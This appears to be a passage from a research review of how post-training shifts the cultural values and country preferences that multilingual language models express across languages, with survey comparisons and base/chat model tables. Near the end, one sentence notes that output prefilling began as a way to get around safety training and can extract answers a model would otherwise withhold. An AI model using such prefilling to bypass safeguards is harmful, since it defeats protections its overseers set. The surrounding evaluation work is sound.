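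An answer counts as changed if the other word has the higher probability after further training. After training on 2,000 sentences of Wikipedia or news text, 7% to 35% of the answers changed, depending on the test language and the training text. After training on religious text, 9% to 43% changed. The Wikipedia text is a useful control because it contains few moral lessons. It changed almost as many answers as scripture did, so much of the change after Bible training may have little to do with the Bible.

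Choenni's doctoral thesis, *Multilinguality and Multiculturalism* (2025), includes this experiment, gives the figures for each combination, and adds English as a training language. For six of the test languages, the table shows the percentage of the smallest mT5's answers that stayed the same after further training on 10,000 Bible sentences.

| Test language | English text | Farsi text | Hindi text | Korean text | Russian text |
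|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 85 | 73 | 90 | 79 | 86 |
| Bengali | 79 | 81 | 78 | 81 | 83 |
| German | 72 | 81 | 71 | 72 | 76 |
| Korean | 82 | 71 | 73 | 58 | 81 |
| Farsi | 69 | 82 | 65 | 69 | 64 |
| Vietnamese | 59 | 64 | 42 | 40 | 46 |

The share of answers that stayed the same after further training depended far more on the test language than on the training language. Averaged across all thirteen test languages, it was between 70% and 75% for every training language, including English. The average for each test language ranged from 50% in Vietnamese to 83% in Romanian. (A table in the published paper lists the Vietnamese figures under Urdu, so it is uncertain which of the two was the least stable.) Fox News, Reuters and the New Yorker each left 79% to 80% of the answers unchanged, so the slant of the news made no visible difference to the amount of change.

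Within each test language, answers changed on mostly the same questions regardless of the language of the training text. Only 14% of the changes were unique to one training language. However, the questions with unstable answers differed between test languages. In a later experiment, by contrast, political training in English shifted answers in five languages in almost the same way.

The changes rarely brought a language's answers closer to those of its own country. Choenni and colleagues compared the profiles with surveys from Germany, Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam. After Bible training, the correlation between German answers and Germany's survey rose by 0.11 on average, but the correlation with Serbia's survey rose by 0.26. The correlation with the home country's survey fell by 0.08 to 0.14 for Urdu (compared with Pakistan), Serbian and Vietnamese. Quran training likewise improved the match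 with the home country only for German.

Training in several languages at once gave more encouraging results. Choenni and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 2,500 Bible sentences in each of the four languages, for a total of 10,000, the same number used for each single-language copy. They tested whether languages with similar profiles belong to countries with similar survey answers. The correlation was 0.12 before further training. Training in one language raised it to between 0.19 (Farsi) and 0.43 (Russian), and training in all four raised it to 0.55. When the four-language training used the Quran instead, the correlation was 0.59.

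Choenni and colleagues also found that training in one language made the profiles very similar to one another, while training in four left them more distinct. They suspect that training in several languages lets the model keep biases specific to each. The benefit was limited to the pattern of similarities between profiles, and each language's profile still matched the surveys poorly.

This differs from the result of Hämmerl and colleagues, who found that training on translated sentences nearly removed the differences. Their model had learned to represent each sentence and its translation alike. mT5 only had to fill gaps in each text separately, so nothing in its training penalized a difference between languages.

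### Does each language store its own values?

The uneven changes led Choenni and colleagues to speculate that mT5 encodes cultural information separately for each language, and more firmly in some than in others. They argue that if the languages shared their values, the same training should have affected them all similarly.

The results don't fit the idea that the model stores values completely separately for each language. Training on 10,000 Bible sentences in Russian, which was not one of the test languages, changed 14% of the answers in Romanian and 54% in Vietnamese. If storage were separate, training in a language should also affect that language most. Korean text did change Korean answers the most, but Farsi text changed Farsi answers the least.

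Uneven change doesn't rule out shared values either. Suppose further training adds 0.5 to the log-odds of "important" in every language. A Romanian answer that starts at −2 stays "unimportant", while a Vietnamese answer that starts at −0.3 becomes "important". A count of changed answers would show a change only in Vietnamese, although both answers moved by the same amount.

The example also suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the model's preference for many of these answers was so weak that any training could change them. This would explain why the Wikipedia text had an effect and why answers to the same questions changed under every training language. Differences between languages in the strength of these preferences, which Choenni and colleagues already assume, would explain the remaining results.

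Their own tracing of the changes supports the same conclusion. They used a method called TRAK to find the 100 training sentences that most influenced each change. When two training languages produced the same change, fewer than 5% of the influential sentences were translations of each other, so the meaning of the text was probably not the main cause. When the training language was Russian, as many as 62% of the influential sentences were the same from one test language to another, which is hard to reconcile with the model storing values separately for each language.

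The results also depend partly on chance. Choenni and colleagues report similar results after repeating the Bible training with another random seed, which changes the random elements of training. In the thesis, however, the published figures for the two seeds are identical for Farsi, Hindi and Korean text, so only the Russian text allows a real comparison. With Russian text, the new seed changed the share of stable answers by 5.5 percentage points on average, and by 15 points in Vietnamese. Many of the differences between training languages are no larger than that. Which languages are least stable also depends on the size of the model. In the largest mT5, they were Turkish and Indonesian.

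Choenni leaves both explanations open, repeating the suspicion that each language has its own store but concluding that the models do not encode cultural biases robustly. The thesis also raises the possibility that the ease of change is an artefact of fill-in-the-blank probes. A later experiment in the thesis shows that answers to these probes can change without training. In English, the chat version of Llama 3 8B failed to give the majority American answer consistently on 117 of the 237 questions. When the prompt included five other statements that reflected American survey answers, the match improved on up to 73% of those questions.

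On the present evidence, weakly held answers explain more of the pattern than separate storage does. Sorting the questions by the log-odds measured before further training would test this directly. If nearly all the changes came from answers whose log-odds started close to zero, separate storage would explain little of the pattern.

### Larger models and later evidence

The mT5 experiment provides only limited evidence about chat models. Choenni and colleagues did most of their analysis on the version with 0.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards and is an older type of model. More importantly, the further training was also text prediction, so the experiment could not show how post-training changes a base model's values.

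Later work on larger pretrained models gives some support to the idea of separate storage. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, searched Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 12 billion parameters for neurons that are active mainly for one language or mainly for one culture. They found the language neurons using Wikipedia in six languages, and the culture neurons using proverbs, literature, survey statements and other material from six cultures. On average, 56.7% of the neurons specific to a culture were not specific to its language. When they switched off these neurons for one culture in Llama 3.1 8B, the model became worse at predicting that culture's texts, with little effect on the other five. The damage was about 76% as large as when they switched off all the neurons specific to that culture.

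These models seem to partly separate cultures from one another, but also to partly separate each culture from its language, which isn't quite what Choenni and colleagues proposed. The experiment measured how well the models predict text, and a model can get worse at that without changing its answers to value questions. A neuron that responds to Persian poetry but not to Persian Wikipedia would count as cultural even if it only tracked style. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports related evidence from chat models, which generally activated a larger share of specialized neurons when the language of a question matched the culture it was about.

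Tests of finished chat models' answers give less support to the idea that each language carries its own values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), models gave mainly secular-rational and self-expression answers in every language except Hindi, where some moved towards traditional and survival values. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* found significant differences between English and Chinese on two of Hofstede's dimensions for GPT, two for DeepSeek, and few for the other models.

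The prompt language can still matter a great deal for culturally specific material. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) tested chat models on 1,623 Arabic prompts and their English and Chinese translations, and scored from 1 to 5 how appropriate the replies were to Arab culture. Gemini 3.1 scored 3.92 in Arabic, 3.26 in English and 3.07 in Chinese. All but one model did worse outside Arabic, though for the weaker ones this partly reflects limited skill in the other languages.

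Later language models also match national surveys poorly, but in a different way. The models that Arora and colleagues tested had no clear national profile. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) lists recurring findings about later models, including that their answers resemble those of people in the United States or other Western countries, even when the question is in another language.

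## Base and chat models compared on opinion surveys in English

Unlike the mT5 experiment, the study by Ryan and colleagues covered real post-training, and it was the first to follow opinions from many countries through the separate stages. They tested nine 7-billion-parameter models, consisting of the base models Llama 2 and Mistral and seven models trained from them. Three were trained from Llama 2. These were Meta's Llama 2 Chat and two stages of Tülu 2, one after SFT and one after DPO. The other four were trained from Mistral and formed two pairs, each with an SFT model and a final chat model. The final model was Zephyr in one pair and Starling, which was trained from the SFT model OpenChat, in the other. Meta never released the SFT stage of Llama 2 Chat, so the effects of its two stages can't be separated.

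Ryan and colleagues picked the country with the most responses in each of seven regions, then kept the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in all seven countries had answered. One question is whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. The table shows the percentage of people who gave each answer.

| Country | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Not a moral issue | Depends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
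| United States | 33 | 16 | 47 | 4 |
| Germany | 41 | 14 | 40 | 4 |
| Australia | 36 | 10 | 46 | 7 |
| Brazil | 29 | 47 | 20 | 3 |
| China | 12 | 42 | 38 | 7 |
| Nigeria | 6 | 69 | 17 | 7 |
| Jordan | 3 | 86 | 11 | 2 |

Ryan and colleagues gave every model, including the base models, forced-choice questions in English. Each prompt was formatted as a conversation that stopped just before the assistant gave the letter of an option. They then compared each model's agreement with the United States to its agreement with each other country.

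For Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, the American lead in agreement, in percentage points, was:

| Compared with | Base model | Chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 | +4.2 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 | +1.7 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 | +6.0 |

The other chat models showed similar trends. Both base models agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, and every model trained from them did the reverse. Post-training therefore moved these models away from some populations relative to others, but it hardly changed how much more they agreed with Americans than with Germans, Australians or Brazilians. German and Australian opinion is often close to American opinion anyway.

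These are small changes in a relative measure. The American lead can grow even when agreement with Americans falls, if agreement with the other country falls further. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' results suggest that the lead also depends on how evenly a model spreads its probability across the answers. On the alcohol question, a model that gave all four options 25% would have an agreement of about 0.90 with the United States, 0.83 with Nigeria and 0.70 with Jordan. On other questions, an even spread will favour other countries. Post-training changes how evenly a model spreads its probability as well as which answers it favours, so some of the change in the table may not reflect a change in values.

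Ryan and colleagues also checked whether the pattern was limited to Western developers by comparing the base and chat versions of two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B and 01.AI's Yi-6B. Qwen's relative agreement with Jordan, China and Nigeria stayed about the same or fell slightly after post-training, and Yi's fell. Yi's result is more surprising because its post-training consisted only of SFT on an instruction dataset almost entirely in Chinese. Training on Chinese text evidently doesn't guarantee a move towards Chinese opinion, at least when the questions are in English.

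The stages of post-training differed most clearly on a test of skill, in which models read transcripts of a word-guessing game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English and had to guess the secret word. The Mistral base model was right about 8% of the time for all three groups. SFT, one of the steps that turned it into Zephyr, raised accuracy by 29 percentage points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers. Preference optimization made much less difference.

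### The languages in the training data

Developers often describe post-training data as English without checking. Ryan and colleagues ran two language detectors on each message in the SFT data for Tülu and Zephyr, and discarded any message on which the detectors disagreed. In the Tülu data, 13.1% of messages were in languages other than English, compared with about 0.1% in UltraChat, the dataset used for Zephyr.

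| Language | Messages in Tülu data | Messages in UltraChat |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,146,844 | 1,458,969 |
| Spanish | 33,091 | 876 |
| French | 30,977 | 359 |
| Korean | 23,293 | 4 |
| Russian | 9,137 | 13 |
| Indonesian | 3,761 | 3 |

Tülu's developers meant to train on English, but their data contained 51 languages. More than four-fifths of the non-English messages came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared. Some languages were still almost absent. Bengali, for example, had 71 messages in the Tülu data and none in UltraChat.

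Ryan and colleagues connect these shares to the models' skills in nine languages. On a multiple-choice reading test, post-training improved scores in most languages and never lowered them significantly. On a harder test, where the models had to copy the answer to a question from a passage, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. All four chat models did worse in Bengali, with drops ranging from 0.8% for Starling to 12.7% for Llama 2 Chat.

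The language mix is a plausible explanation, but Tülu and Zephyr also differ in their base models, their tasks and the sources of their example answers. To isolate the effect of the language mix, researchers could train two copies of one base model on the same data, but leave out the messages in other languages for one copy.

If Tülu's answers to moral questions in Korean changed after SFT, the cause could be English training that carried over to Korean, or the 23,293 Korean messages. ChatGPT wrote the replies in the shared conversations, so those messages could also have passed on some of the values ChatGPT expresses in Korean.

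### A biased reward model and the chat model trained with it

The makers of Starling trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences. To measure how that reward model scored countries, Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as which country has the best flag and which one people never want to visit. They inserted the names of 181 countries into a standard answer to each question and ranked the countries by score, reversing the order for questions about something bad.

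Averaged over all the questions, the reward model ranked the United States above 99.4% of the other countries, behind only Morocco. Countries in central Africa and the Middle East tended to rank low. The ranking also closely matched American public opinion. Among the countries that US adults rated in Gallup polls, its rank correlation was 0.93 with the 2017 poll and 0.85 with the 2023 poll. This pattern may not come directly from American raters, since a reward model can also inherit values from its base model.

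Starling did not acquire the reward model's bias. Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries again, this time using perplexity to measure how probable the same answers were under each language model. Starling's ranking stayed close to those of Mistral and the other models trained from Mistral, and had little in common with the reward model's. They suggest that questions about countries probably didn't come up in Starling's preference training, so the reward model did not reward or penalize such answers and Starling kept the preferences it had learned in pretraining.

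This is a useful warning against inferring a chat model's values from its reward model. But perplexity is an imprecise measure of bias. A sentence about a country that rarely appears in text will have high perplexity even if the model favors that country, so rankings within a model family would stay similar even if training had changed the advice a model writes. Asking the chat models to choose between countries in their own words would better test whether the bias had carried over.

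### Closer averages, narrower populations

Kim and Baek (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology*, reached a more favourable view of post-training. They asked Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi models 209 WVS questions in English and added the name of one of 55 countries before the answer. They placed the options on a scale from −1 to 1, calculated each model's average position on every question, and correlated these averages with the survey's.

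The chat versions of Llama 2 (13 and 70 billion parameters) and both sizes of Yi matched the surveys much better than their base models did. Kim and Baek conclude that post-training makes models judge cultural values more like humans. The models still matched Western countries better than others, and correlations were especially low for Asia. Yi did relatively well outside the West, which Kim and Baek attribute to the large amount of Chinese in its pretraining data.

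This is compatible with the findings of Ryan and colleagues. A prompt that names Nigeria tests whether a model can predict Nigerian opinion, while one that names no country tests which opinion the model expresses by default. Post-training could improve the model's predictions while moving its default answers closer to those of Americans. Some of the improvement may also come from a better ability to answer multiple-choice questions, since the answers of a base model that favours option "A" regardless of the question will correlate poorly with those of every country.

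Averages also leave out disagreement within a country. Ziaei, whose role-play test showed that SFT halved the spread of simulated WVS answers, also measured accuracy and the distance between the simulated and real distributions. SFT of the Llama 3.1 70B base model, the first stage of Tülu 3, raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, to 51.2%, but the Wasserstein distance to the human distributions grew from 0.52 to 0.71 and was still 0.69 after DPO. The test used only six questions and the margins of error overlap, so the increase in distance is less certain than the loss of spread.

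Ziaei also found that supervised fine-tuning reduced the spread of simulated answers less for Western, rich and democratic countries than for others. Further training on World Values Survey answers produced the most accurate predictions but widened this gap. The resulting model kept 70% to 87% of the human spread for the Western group and 11% for Nigeria. A model can therefore predict the most common Nigerian answer more often while presenting Nigerians as nearly unanimous.

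### Different directions in different model families

The models in these studies mostly moved towards Western opinion, or at least not away from it. A newer test suggests that post-training does not shift models in a single direction on how much weight to give local custom. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) uses scenarios in which a cultural norm conflicts with someone's personal preference. For example, a guest at a meal in India can wait for the host to begin, as custom expects, or start while the food is hot. The models chose between following the norm and allowing the preference, with the options in random order. Varying the countries, ages and genders of the people involved produced 318,720 cases, all in English.

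Post-training moved Llama 3.1 8B strongly towards personal preference and Qwen3 4B slightly in the same direction. DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B moved towards the norm, and Mistral moved furthest. In one set of tests, the chat version of Llama allowed the preference in 33% of cases, DeepSeek in 16%, Qwen in 14%, OLMo 2 in 2% and Mistral in 0.02%. Llama's rate was 74% in another analysis in the paper, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size.

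Borah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the developers' descriptions of their models. Meta says it used human feedback to make Llama helpful and safe, and this training might teach a model to treat a person's stated preference as a goal it should serve. Mistral describes its chat model mainly as a demonstration that its base model is easy to fine-tune. OLMo 2 fits this explanation poorly, since its developers also used preference optimization and its chat version almost always follows the norm. Borah and colleagues present the link only as a correlation, and the descriptions contain little information about the training data.

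Alternatively, some base models may have chosen answers almost at random, which would make any consistent answer from the chat version look like a large shift.

Whether Llama's shift is a move towards American individualism depends on how Americans themselves answer. Borah and colleagues put 63 of the scenarios to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. American participants allowed the personal preference less often when choosing for themselves than when judging what was socially appropriate. In its own choices, Llama allowed the preference most often in scenarios set in Australia, Brazil and New Zealand, and least often in those set in Bangladesh, South Sudan and Pakistan. That looks more like a stereotype about which countries have strict norms than a single level of individualism applied everywhere.

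### A regression over 106 models

Tests of a few model families can't show what post-training does on average. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger sample of 106 models, 83 of them open, in *Do LLMs Have Values?* They asked each model 242 WVS questions in 625 situations and converted the answers into scores on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include tradition, security and self-direction. Five language models voted on which of the ten values each question measured.

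To separate the effect of post-training from those of size and model family, Zhang and colleagues specify this regression for each value $d$:

$$v_d = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N + \beta_2 \,\text{chat} + \beta_3 \,\text{family} + \epsilon$$

Here $v_d$ is the model's score under a neutral prompt, $N$ is its number of parameters, and "chat" is 0 for a base model and 1 for a chat model. The family term lets model families, such as Llama and Qwen, start from different levels. The error term $\epsilon$ is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain. The coefficient $\beta_2$ would be the average difference between chat and base models of the same size and family. A value of 0.1 for tradition would mean chat models score 0.1 higher on tradition than comparable base models.

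Zhang and colleagues do not report the fitted coefficients, so the regression gives no estimate of the effect of post-training. Even with them, $\beta_2$ would be hard to interpret, because it represents a single effect of post-training for all families. If post-training raised tradition by 0.2 in one family and lowered it by 0.2 in another, $\beta_2$ could be zero. Zhang and colleagues did observe differences between families, which an interaction between the chat and family terms would capture.

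The reported measurements cover 24 matched pairs, 18 from Qwen and 6 from Llama. They give each model's distance from the centre of the human WVS responses on a two-dimensional map of the ten values. A selection shows how much the results vary.

| Matched pair | Base model's distance | Chat model's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.02 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.70 | 7.74 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6.38 | 2.90 |
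| Qwen3 0.6B | 2.41 | 10.60 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.62 | 1.80 |

The chat model was closer to the human centre than its base model in 11 of the 24 pairs and further away in 13. Zhang and colleagues describe Qwen's post-training as moving values almost directly towards humans, but the chat model was closer in only nine of the 18 Qwen pairs and further away in the rest. UMAP, the method that produced the map, preserves which points are neighbours better than it preserves long distances, so the larger distances are only a rough guide. A model can also change its values a great deal while staying the same distance from the centre.

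In the original ten dimensions, the two most different national populations were 0.484 apart. Most of the models Zhang and colleagues compared with these populations were further than that from every country. A chat model can therefore be nearer to Americans than to Jordanians and still not answer much like either.

### What answers in English leave open

These studies used questions entirely or mainly in English, so they can show whose survey answers a model's English answers approach after post-training. In the models that Ryan and colleagues tested, the answers moved toward those of Americans, Germans and Australians rather than those of Jordanians, Chinese or Nigerians. This matters to anyone who uses a chat model in English, including many people in Nigeria.

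Comparisons in English alone can't show how post-training changed the answers in other languages. Depending on how far those answers moved, the same change in English could accompany an equal shift in every language, smaller differences between languages, or a new difference between them.

Naming a country in an English prompt doesn't show how a model would answer in that country's language. Llama's deference to custom when the prompt names Bangladesh shows what it associates with the country in English, and it might answer quite differently in Bengali. Ryan and colleagues tested their models in nine languages, but only on reading comprehension and factual questions.

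English questionnaires may make chat models appear more Western. Nguyen and Ahmad argue that the usual finding of Western bias reflects the short English questionnaire more than the training data. Their main example is AceGPT, the model built for Arabic, which did not move towards Arab values on this test. But AceGPT never answered the question about national pride, so it could not be placed properly on the map of cultural values. A model trained to reflect Arab culture might also express it more readily in Arabic. A shift may therefore have occurred even though the English test did not detect one.

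The models that Ryan and colleagues collected could be used to test directly whether English training changes the opinions a model expresses in Korean. The SFT data used in training Zephyr contained only four messages in Korean. If the model's Korean answers moved as far towards American opinion as its English ones, English training would be the likely cause. The same result in Tülu would be ambiguous, because its training data included thousands of Korean messages.

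## Seven base and chat pairs judging international disputes in three languages

Bladon and Bent put the same questions to matched pairs of base and chat models in English, French and Chinese, so their results can show whether post-training changed the answers equally in each language. Each question describes an incident between countries, and the model chooses the country that acted more justifiably. Other work on the subject, such as *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), which covers US-China tensions, tested only chat models.

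The models in the seven pairs have 7 to 9 billion parameters each, and every pair comes from a different developer. Three of the developers are Western: Mistral AI in France, and Meta (Llama 3) and Google (Gemma 4) in the United States. The other four are Chinese: Alibaba (Qwen 2.5), Baichuan (Baichuan 2), 01.AI (Yi 1.5) and Zhipu AI (GLM 4).

### Swapped roles and opposite questions

Bladon and Bent wrote 79 scenarios of 13 types, including border skirmishes, cyberattacks, espionage and trade disputes. Each scenario has blanks for two countries, which they filled with all 28 pairings of Australia, Canada, China, France, Indonesia, Japan, the United States and Venezuela. In one scenario, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A blames a navigation error, while B says the incursion was deliberate.

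Bladon and Bent run each scenario twice, swapping the countries the second time, and average the two scores. If a Chinese aircraft enters Indonesian airspace and the model sides with China, it might favour China, whichever country lost its crew, or whichever answer is labelled "A". Suppose a model leans towards China by 1 log-odds and towards the letter "A" by 0.5. China then scores 1.5 as country A and 0.5 as country B, and the average is 1. The swap also cancels any preference for the intruder or the defender, because the countries trade roles. Each type of scenario also has a version that names the aggressor first and another that names the defender first.

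Bladon and Bent also ask which country acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should choose China for the first question and Indonesia for the second. If it chooses China both times, it is probably reacting to the name or its position. They excluded a DeepSeek model because its base version's scores on the two questions had a correlation of +0.91 across scenarios. A real preference should make the correlation negative.

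The main results use only the 31 scenarios in which the two questions gave opposite leanings in at least 70% of the 42 combinations of model and language. Because the tested models' answers determine which scenarios are kept, this filter could make preferences look stronger than they are. But it doesn't favour any particular country, and changing the threshold made little difference. At 50%, which keeps 75 scenarios, every effect had the same direction. At 90%, which keeps 18, the score of Qwen's chat model rose only from 2.91 to 3.05.

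### Near-neutral base models and divided chat models

A positive score means the model favours China over the other countries. A score of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a score of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1.

In English, six of the seven base models scored between −0.73 and −0.15, which Bladon and Bent describe as near neutral. Qwen's base model scored −0.15, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and its chat model scored +2.91, a rise in probability from about 46% to 95% in China's favour. The three Western chat models all leaned against China (Mistral −2.77, Gemma −1.01, Llama −0.96). The other Chinese chat models scored +0.17 (Baichuan), −0.10 (GLM) and −0.72 (Yi), so Qwen's was the only chat model that clearly favoured China.

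Bladon and Bent conclude that post-training, rather than pretraining, creates these preferences. By contrast, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (2026) found that instruction tuning reduces bias.

Six of the seven families (all but Yi) moved in the direction associated with the developer's country, which is away from China for Western models and towards it for Chinese ones. If each direction were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight (binomial p = 0.125). A t-test that also uses the size of each shift gives p = 0.032, but more than half of the total shift comes from Qwen and Mistral. The status of GLM's base model is also doubtful, as explained below. Bladon and Bent don't report the tests without GLM, but p-values calculated from their figures are 0.22 and about 0.07. The pattern is plausible, but seven families are too few to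 establish it.

"The developer's direction" is also only a rough description of the results. Mistral's chat model moved away from China, but in English it also leaned against France, with a score of −1.46. Qwen's preference for China depended heavily on the other country in the dispute. Its score was 4.39 against Japan and 4.34 against the United States, but only 1.11 against Venezuela and 0.78 against Indonesia. Yi favoured China only against the United States and, very slightly, Japan.

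Bladon and Bent say their data can't show whether Alibaba intended Qwen to favour China or whether the preference was a side effect. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the labelling rules for Qwen's reward model required answers to be free of bias about nationality and politics. If the labellers followed those rules, the preference could be a side effect of other training data, or of what the labellers considered neutral.

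### The gap between English and Chinese

Prompting in Chinese instead of English made five of the seven chat models more favourable to China, while Qwen and Baichuan became less favourable. That split could easily be chance (p = 0.45). Bladon and Bent also tested whether Chinese prompts have a stronger pro-China effect on chat models than on their base models. The average difference was 0.20 log-odds (p = 0.66), so the study does not support the idea that post-training generally makes models more pro-China in Chinese.

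In that test, changes in opposite directions cancel out. Qwen's base model was 0.13 more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, while its chat model was 0.99 less favourable. The language gap became much larger, but this enters the test as a negative change and offsets the growth in other families. Comparing the sizes of the gaps, regardless of direction, is a better way to see whether post-training flattens differences between languages.

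Bladon and Bent don't make that comparison. The table below is calculated from their published scores, and the averages and tests based on it are not in their paper either. A positive gap means that a model favours China more in Chinese than in English. The last column shows the shift in Chinese, which is the shift in English plus the change in the gap. The shifts for Llama and Gemma are approximate because Bladon and Bent report them only through a range and an average.

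| Family | Shift in English after post-training | Gap in base model | Gap in chat model | Shift in Chinese after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −2.04 | +0.60 | +2.64 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 | about −0.75 | +0.06 | +0.69 | about −0.1 |
| Gemma 4 | about −0.75 | +0.13 | +0.61 | about −0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | +3.06 | +0.13 | −0.99 | +1.94 |
| Baichuan 2 | +0.42 | +0.32 | −0.47 | −0.37 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.25 | +0.22 | +0.88 | +0.41 |
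| GLM 4 | +1.36 | +0.81 | +0.25 | +0.80 |

The average size of the gap was 0.32 log-odds in the base models and 0.93 in the chat models, and the gap grew in six of the seven families. Without Mistral, whose scores are the least reliable, the average was 0.28 in the base models and 0.65 in the chat models.

Only GLM's gap shrank, whereas flattening would require all of them to shrink. The gaps changed in size by 0.15 to 2.04, which doesn't fit a uniform shift. Sharpening can't explain the results for Qwen and Baichuan, whose gaps changed direction.

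The last column suggests that the gaps arose in post-training, which moved the Western models away from China by 0.7 to 2.0 log-odds in English but by no more than about 0.3 in Chinese. This could be because the training was mostly in English and carried over only partly to Chinese, although other explanations are possible. Across all seven families, the average size of the shift was about 1.2 in English and 0.6 in Chinese.

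Qwen's results don't fit the idea that a model expresses the views of each language's speakers. Its chat model favoured China most in English (2.91 log-odds), less in Chinese (1.92) and least in French (0.89). Bladon and Bent suggest that the English score was already saturated, so Chinese prompts couldn't raise it further. But log-odds have no upper limit, and Qwen scored 4.95 in English on disputes over sovereignty. Even if saturation prevented a rise, it wouldn't explain why the score was about 1 lower in Chinese than in English.

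GLM may be the exception partly because of its training data, but training in both languages is not enough to explain why its gap shrank. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes post-training that focused on both Chinese and English. GLM and Qwen are the only families whose answers moved towards China in both languages, yet Qwen's gap grew.

Seven families provide only weak evidence that gaps usually grow. If growth and shrinkage were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur one time in eight. A paired t-test on the sizes of the gaps gives a p-value of about 0.09. Sampling noise could also account for some of the growth, because random errors make absolute gaps look larger and some chat models' scores were much noisier than their base models'. The margin of error for Qwen's English score was 0.19 in the base model and 0.85 in the chat model. The figures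 also cover only one pair of languages and attitudes towards one country. They still count against the claim that post-training routinely makes a model's answers more alike across languages, since on this topic the gap shrank in only one of the seven families.

### Mistral's preference for France

The answers from Mistral's chat model went against France in English (−1.46 log-odds) but slightly favoured it in French (+0.45). The difference of 1.91 is statistically clear within this model. Bladon and Bent treat it as an example of how using a developer's own language can bring out a preference for the developer's country, and note that they had only one French model to test.

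They also call it the only positive score for France among the chat models, but their table shows five others in French: 0.57 for Gemma, 0.39 for Yi, 0.34 for Baichuan, 0.27 for Llama and 0.15 for GLM. Only Qwen was negative. Gemma and Llama, both American, also went from slightly negative in English to positive in French. Mistral's score moved by far the most, but French prompts seem to make some models more favourable to France, regardless of who made them. This isn't a general rule, since Yi was 1.24 log-odds less favourable to France in French than in English.

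The size of Mistral's move and its gap between English and Chinese are also uncertain, because its chat model rarely gave either answer letter in English.

French prompts also made all four Chinese chat models less favourable to China than English prompts did. The difference ranged from 0.32 log-odds in Yi to 2.02 in Qwen.

### Answer-format corrections for GLM and Yi

Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, describe two ways that reading a model's answer from the first token of its reply can fail. The model may start with other words, as in "I believe the answer is A", or it may start with a letter that isn't its answer, as in "A possible answer could be C". Their remedy, called prefilling, is to write the start of the reply for the model, such as "The correct option is:", and then read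 the next token. In eight chat models, this raised average accuracy on multiple-choice tests by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points.

GLM's chat model starts its replies with a line break, so the two answer letters had a combined probability of about 3 in 100 million as the first token. Bladon and Bent let the model write 15 replies, and each one was a line break followed by a letter in brackets, so the model was answering, though the low probability could easily be mistaken for a refusal. When they supplied the line break themselves, the letters had a combined probability of at least 0.91, and the model's score for China was −0.10.

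Yi's chat model is less predictable. It gives a 40% probability to an opening bracket, as in "(A)", and most of the rest to words such as "Given" and "I", which begin a longer answer. Supplying the bracket raised the combined probability of the answer letters to 1.00 and changed the model's English score from −0.22 to −0.72. The base model scored −0.47, so post-training appeared to move Yi towards China before the correction and away from China after it.

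The correction is safer for GLM than for Yi. GLM nearly always starts with a line break, so supplying one hardly changes its behaviour. Yi starts with a bracket less than half the time, and the replies that would have begun with "Given" might have reached a different answer without the prefilled bracket. In a test of knowledge, rising accuracy shows that prefilling works, but these disputes have no correct answer, so its effect is harder to check. Cappelletti and colleagues also note that prefilling began as a way to get around safety training, so it can extract an answer the model would not otherwise have given.

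Bladon and Bent also made a smaller correction. In some models, "A" is a different token after a space than after a bracket, so they added up the probabilities of each letter's variants. On Yi, this barely changed the relative preferences.

### Changes to the wording and invented countries

Bladon and Bent tried three other prompt wordings, such as "Who was in the right?", on the chat versions of Qwen and Mistral. None reversed either model's leaning, though the strength varied by about 30%. In the main comparison, only the chat models' prompts included a sentence saying that both sides had valid perspectives. Removing it from those prompts, or adding it to the base models', changed the results by only about 0.3 log-odds. The difference in prompts therefore doesn't explain the main result, at least in these two families.

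Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible weakened its preference. Its score fell from 3.09 to 1.37 on the question of which country acted more justifiably, and went from −3.11 to −1.99 on the opposite question. Averaged over the two questions, a little over half of the preference remained.

Among eight invented countries, Qwen most favoured Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, and least favoured Bretherland, which sounds English. Mistral ranked Bretherland first and put Zhaodong well below neutral. The models can't have learned facts about places that don't exist, so the sound of a name is enough to produce a preference. That preference could still come from pretraining, where a model could learn to associate such names with real countries.

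Bladon and Bent also combined a scenario in one language with a question in the other, to find out which part of the prompt causes the language effect. The scores are for China.

| Scenario and question | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Both English | −3.02 | +3.09 |
| Chinese scenario, English question | −0.03 | +2.52 |
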